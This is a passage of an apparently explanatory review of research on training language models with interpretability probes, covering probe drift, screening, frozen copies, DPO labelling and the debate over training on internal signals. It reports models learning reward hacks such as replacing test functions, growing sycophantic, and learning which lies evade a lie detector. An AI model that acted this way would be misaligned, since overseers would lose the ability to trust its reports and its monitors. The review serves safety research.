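The difference is surprising, since a new seed changes little besides the order of the problems. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must match a training run very closely to prevent drift. One group had only three runs, so I would be cautious about the exact explanation. The result for the new seeds is the one that matters to a developer, because to get the other result, a team would have to complete a training run, let the model learn the hack, and then train again on the same data in the same order, which is too expensive for large models.

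### Dropping flagged responses

A developer can screen out a flagged response instead of penalising it, so that it doesn't count towards its group's average reward or affect which responses become more likely. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, screening with a probe produced no drift.

The likely reason is that screening removes the reward for a low probe score. Under the standard penalty, an honest but wrong answer gets −2.5 points if the probe flags it and 0.5 if it doesn't. When each group contains many wrong answers, much of what the model learns is how to avoid false alarms. Screening drops the flagged answer and compares the rest on task performance alone.

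Screening didn't stop semantic evasion. A hack the probe misses still earns full reward, so training makes that kind of hack more common. These runs showed no drift, which is further evidence that practising hacks isn't enough to cause it, although the hacks that got through already had low scores, so their scores had less room to fall.

Even when the researchers screened with the true labels, hacking broke out in four of ten runs. They counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the test function and its solution was wrong. A response that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in training with full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the function. A penalty trains the model against hacking, whereas screening only withholds examples of it. A developer who screens should therefore also remove attempts and near misses, which requires a low threshold.

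A low threshold does less harm in screening than in a deployed monitor, because a false alarm wastes a training example instead of blocking a user. In the medical environment, Wong and colleagues therefore chose a threshold at which their weak sycophancy probe had flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of acceptable ones in advance tests. Screening with this probe, combined with easier questions, cut sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. A penalty from the same probe at a higher threshold had not reduced sycophancy.

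The same recipe reduced hacking by only 9 points on biographies. The probe had caught 68% of invented biographies in advance tests but caught only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking increased. Screening and easier prompts made the result slightly worse. In that environment, a more capable language-model judge with a low threshold cut hacking by 86 points.

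## Using an internal signal in training while keeping it informative

If a probe reads the model being trained, its score can drift even when no gradient passes through the probe, as Wong and colleagues found, because the model's weights keep changing. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a probe that no gradient passes through from a probe that reads fixed weights.

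### Running the probe on a frozen copy

The most direct protection is to store a frozen copy of the original model and run the probe on that:

`reward(x) = p(h_original(x))`

The trained model writes the response x, and the frozen copy processes it to produce the activations. Because the copy's weights never change, the reward is a fixed function of the text. The trained model can therefore raise the reward only by writing different text, not by representing the same text differently. The new text may be better, or the probe may misjudge it. Using a frozen copy thus prevents drift from affecting the reward but doesn't prevent semantic evasion.

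The copy uses memory and has to process every response. But training with a KL penalty already runs a reference model on each response, and if that model stays fixed, the probe can read its activations with almost no extra memory or computation.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, one of Google's open models, to correct its own false claims. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what a model represents internally. They trained four probes, which read layer 20 or layers 20 and 30 of the original model's 48:

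- A localisation probe marks the words that make up each factual claim.
- A classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- A correction probe grades attempts to replace a false claim with a true one.
- A retraction probe grades attempts to withdraw a claim without replacing it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the labels. It used web search to check about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and found no support for 23% of them. It then graded Gemma's attempts to correct or retract those claims. Only 15% of the attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

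During training, Gemma answers a question, and the classification probe flags each claim it rates at least 70% likely to be false. In a separate context, Gemma decides whether to keep, correct or retract each flagged claim and writes a short continuation. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma answers that the baseball player Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles, then corrects the number to seven.

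Gemma makes 32 attempts per claim, and either the correction probe or the retraction probe scores them. Retractions earn at most 0.65 because they are easier. The original Gemma also checks the wording of each attempt. An unreadable attempt scores −0.2 and a vague one scores 0, which rules out some of the strange texts that might fool a probe.

### What produced the 58% reduction

The full system reduced false claims by 58% on held-out questions. The table divides this reduction into false claims the model no longer writes, those it avoids after seeing earlier corrections in its own answer, and those it corrects or retracts. All figures are percentages of the original model's false claims, and rounding affects some totals.

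| System | No longer written | Avoided after earlier corrections | Corrected or retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, corrections inserted into the answer | 0.0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate | 10.0 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| Same, best of 32 attempts | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

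For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes 90 on its own, and the full system leaves 42. Running the probes on the original model and inserting its corrections achieves more than half of the total reduction without any training. Training adds about 26 points. Choosing the best of 32 attempts adds only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the evaluation would miss any mistakes that the probes had learned from Gemini.

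Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. With 32,768 attempts per step, that is about 0.04 cents per attempt for the probes and 3.5 cents for Gemini.

These figures exclude the cost of labelling data for the probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 attempts, which comes to roughly $23,000 at 3.5 cents each, and also checked the 5 million claims. A developer pays for this labelling only once, so the saving grows with the length of training.

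### Whether the probes still worked

After training, the team ran the probes on the trained model's own activations because serving two models would double the memory needed. The localisation and classification probes together caught 56 to 61% of false claims, and 85 to 88% of their flags were correct. These probes determined which claims Gemma worked on, but training never rewarded Gemma for changing their scores.

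The correction and retraction probes did supply the reward. When they were used to pick the best of 32 attempts, the shares of claims corrected and retracted were about the same whether the probes ran on the trained model or the frozen copy.

This result is encouraging but weak. It comes from a single training run. In the main results, picking the best attempt made little difference, so a probe could lose a lot of accuracy without changing the outcome much. The test also compares attempts only with each other, so it can't detect a shift that lowers every score equally. Goodfire's own summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, calls it "only a first data point".

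Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, added more evidence in November 2026. They trained a model to be less harmful, using a probe whose direction was the difference between average activations with and without harmful content. When they ran this probe on a frozen copy of the model, the trained model was less harmful at the same level of usefulness than when they used probes that they kept updating. It also remained easier to monitor.

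Fel and colleagues also report that the original probes stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through their scores, which seems to conflict with the drift that Wong and colleagues found. The models and tasks differ, and the measures may too. Wong and colleagues looked at scores and at recall with a fixed threshold. Fel and colleagues used AUROC in their image and sycophancy experiments, and AUROC does not change when all scores shift by the same amount.

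### Labelling preference pairs with a probe

A developer can also use a probe before training starts, to choose or label the examples. The probe reads the original model's activations, and the labels stay fixed during training. The trained model gets no scores for its new responses, so it can't learn by trial and error which ones the probe scores incorrectly. However, the probe's mistakes carry over into the training data.

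Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on labelled pairs. Its loss is:

`loss = −log(sigmoid(β × (d_preferred − d_rejected)))`

For each response, d is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that response to the original model's. The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with β × d as the reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

Wehner and Fritz used DPO in their toxicity experiments. They generated five replies to each of 10,000 prompts with Gemma-3-1B, then used a probe on layer 20 to select the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. Other runs used a text classifier or the average of ten probes. They then tested the trained models with the labelling probes, with probes held out from the labelling, and with new probes trained on those models' activations.

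| Source of the labels | Toxic replies (%) | AUROC, labelling probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The three methods reduced this by similar amounts, given that each rate comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

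Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe labels encourage the model to keep the distinction that the probe detects, but single runs can't establish this. The new probe's score of 0.770 is odd, since a probe fitted to the new activations should do at least as well as an old one. A shortage of toxic examples might explain it. The original probes were trained on 500 replies each, and a model that is toxic 11% of the time produces only about 55 toxic replies in 500.

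Using ten probes helped in these runs, but not when the researchers sent a loss through the probes. In that experiment, held-out probes reached 0.943 after the model was trained against ten probes and 0.947 after it was trained against one. Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can retrain probes has little need for many of them.

### When a lie detector teaches honesty

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests when this kind of labelling backfires. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to a question about facts in the prompt. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer denies an incident that the prompt describes. For the detector, they used 5% of the examples to train a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

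The paper's simulated human labellers prefer lies unless the detector flags them. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the labellers choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time (the paper gives 5% for the second figure).

The detector was not used after labelling. In some runs, the model was trained directly on the pairs with DPO. In others, the pairs were used to train a reward model, which then scored responses from the model being trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt.

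With GRPO, the share of the trained model's answers that were deceptive depended heavily on the detector's recall, rising from 8% at 95% recall to 93% at 57% recall. The share rose sharply at a recall of roughly 70 to 75%, and below that more than 85% of answers were deceptive. With DPO, the share changed more gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall.

Even at 57% recall, a model that lied without regard to the detector would average 2 × 0.43 − 0.57 = 0.29 points, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The GRPO model must therefore have learned which lies get past the detector. Cundy and Gleave think DPO avoids this because the model never tries out its own answers. But one DPO run with a recall of about 80% left 15% of answers deceptive, more than the best GRPO run.

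The weight of the KL penalty also mattered. At about 70% recall, the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time when the weight was below 0.05, and raising the weight brought deception close to zero. At about 90% recall, the weight made much less difference. The penalty helps because it keeps the model close to an honest starting point. If the model were already deceptive, the penalty would tend to preserve the deception.

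The trained model evaded the detector only through its text, because Cundy and Gleave computed the detector's scores from the original model's activations. Many of the lies that passed still scored higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false positives. Lowering the threshold before labelling is better, because a false alarm at that stage only means that someone has to review another example. Accepting a 1% false positive rate instead of 0.1% raised recall from about 68% to 91%.

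Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90%, a method like DPO, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate monitor to check for evasion. The exact thresholds may not carry over to other settings, because the study used one dataset and simulated labellers, and a more accurate reward model led to more deception at the same recall.

### When no single example shows the problem

Labelling or filtering examples works only if the probe can tell which ones contain the problem. Fel and colleagues studied a case where no single example clearly contains it. The developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, trained it using DPO, with preferred answers mostly from a strong model and rejected answers from a weak one. OLMo became much more likely to change its answer when a user objected, although a language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples. Removing 30,000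 pairs that a sycophancy probe had flagged reduced the effect only slightly.

A penalty on using sycophancy, rather than on representing it, worked much better:

`penalty = λ × ((∇s · v) × (h · v))²`

Here v is the direction of sycophancy, and h · v measures how far the activation lies along it. The model's preference for one answer over another is s, and ∇s · v measures how much s would change if the activation moved along v. The penalty can fall to zero while the model still represents sycophancy, as long as s doesn't depend on that representation. Similarly, a model that screens job applications could represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision.

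This penalty reduced sycophancy and preserved general abilities in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a retrained linear probe separated the cases perfectly throughout training.

### Why a retrained probe can recover the signal

As in the two-number example, a retrained probe can follow information that has moved to a new direction. Fel and colleagues set out five levels of monitoring, each of which changes more of the original monitor:

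1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Retrain a linear probe on the same layer.
3. Train a nonlinear probe on the same layer.
4. Read a different layer.
5. Use a different model to judge the input or output.

One of their image experiments shows why it is worth using more than a linear probe. They trained a 12-layer model to tell landbirds from waterbirds, then applied LEACE at layer 9 to remove information about the background. LEACE makes the average activation the same for both backgrounds, which leaves almost no background information that a linear probe can use. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44, and a retrained linear probe reached only 0.59.

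A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, because the background affected how the entries varied together, much like the product a × b in the earlier example. Within two layers, the model had turned this pattern back into a simple direction, and linear probes worked again.

Retraining needs labelled examples, and new examples of a behaviour become rare once training has mostly removed it. A developer can run stored texts through the new model instead, but these won't include any new form of the behaviour.

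If a developer trains a model against a fixed probe, they can probably train a new probe afterwards. Putting each retrained probe back into the training objective is riskier. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda expects this to make training more effective, but also to produce models that are hard to probe at all.

The bird experiments support part of this. When the penalty used a fixed background direction, the model began to represent the background along a different direction. Updating the penalty's direction every 50 steps tracked this change and raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from about 85% to 95%.

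The effect on monitoring depended on the form of the penalty. When Fel and colleagues penalised only ∇s · v at the last layer, the original probe's AUROC stayed near 1. The penalty that includes h · v can also fall to zero if the model stops representing the background. This seems to have happened with regular updates, as even a retrained nonlinear probe failed. Losing the probe did no harm here because the model had also stopped using the background, but it would be dangerous if the unwanted behaviour continued in a form that no probe could read.

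### Keeping some detectors for testing only

A developer can keep some probes out of the model's training. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes read the same layer as the probes used in training and were trained on the same kind of data. They can reveal a change that affects one probe's direction, but may fail along with that probe if the whole layer changes.

A probe on another layer gives more protection against that. The LEACE experiment and the local drift that Wong and colleagues found both suggest that one layer can stay readable when another doesn't. A probe trained on different data helps if the training probe's mistakes come from the examples it was trained on. Semantic evasion can still get past all of these probes.

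Held-out probes also lose their independence if their results guide training. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score has selected for that score, even though no gradient or reward used it.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath, proposes a similar split for interpretability in general. Training would use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and a final test would use slower, more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. McGrath concedes that different tools may share assumptions and fail together, and that the scheme would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a frontier model.

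### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many AI safety researchers think developers should not train on internal signals at all. Wehner and Fritz trace the label "The Most Forbidden Technique" for this practice to a 2025 essay by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Critics want to keep interpretability as a test that training hasn't influenced. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If training on activations seems to remove the bad behaviour, the behaviour may only have become harder to see, and the developer has nothing deeper to check.

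The drift in fixed probes, with and without gradients, is strong evidence that training can damage a probe. Cundy and Gleave's results raise a separate concern, because their detector became nearly useless on the trained model's lies even though it still read the same fixed activations.

McGrath agrees that simple versions of the method fail, but argues that others succeed because they don't work against gradient descent. Nanda explains that training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward, so fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning the desired behaviour.

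Prasad and colleagues' results fit this account, since their model could earn rewards honestly. Wong and colleagues' finding that including easier problems reduced reward hacking, with or without a monitor, also fits. But the most favourable evidence on frozen copies and retrained probes comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in these methods, and independent replications would make it more convincing.

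Nanda's claim is narrower than McGrath's. Nanda doesn't know whether companies should use such methods on frontier models, but argues that researchers should find out. Nanda doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to rely on it in an audit, and so also questions how much there is to lose.

Nine months later, Nanda co-authored the study by Wong and colleagues. The study found drift under a reward penalty, which supports the critics. It found no drift under screening, and this supports Nanda's view that the details of the method matter.

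Another argument in the post's comments is that ordinary reward models are essentially probes on the last layer, and that training against them hasn't ruined interpretability. This comparison supports using probes on a frozen copy more than probes on the model being trained, because an ordinary reward model has its own fixed trunk.

One commenter worries that companies will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda replies that research into whether a method does this would be easy and should be a high priority.

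Nanda answers the argument about held-out tests by saying that interpretability includes many tools, and that some may keep working when others fail. Fel and colleagues' results support this for image backgrounds, sycophancy and known reward hacks, all of which they could label. The critics' case is strongest for kinds of deception that developers haven't yet recognised, because without labelled examples a developer could neither retrain a probe nor find out that the old one had stopped working.
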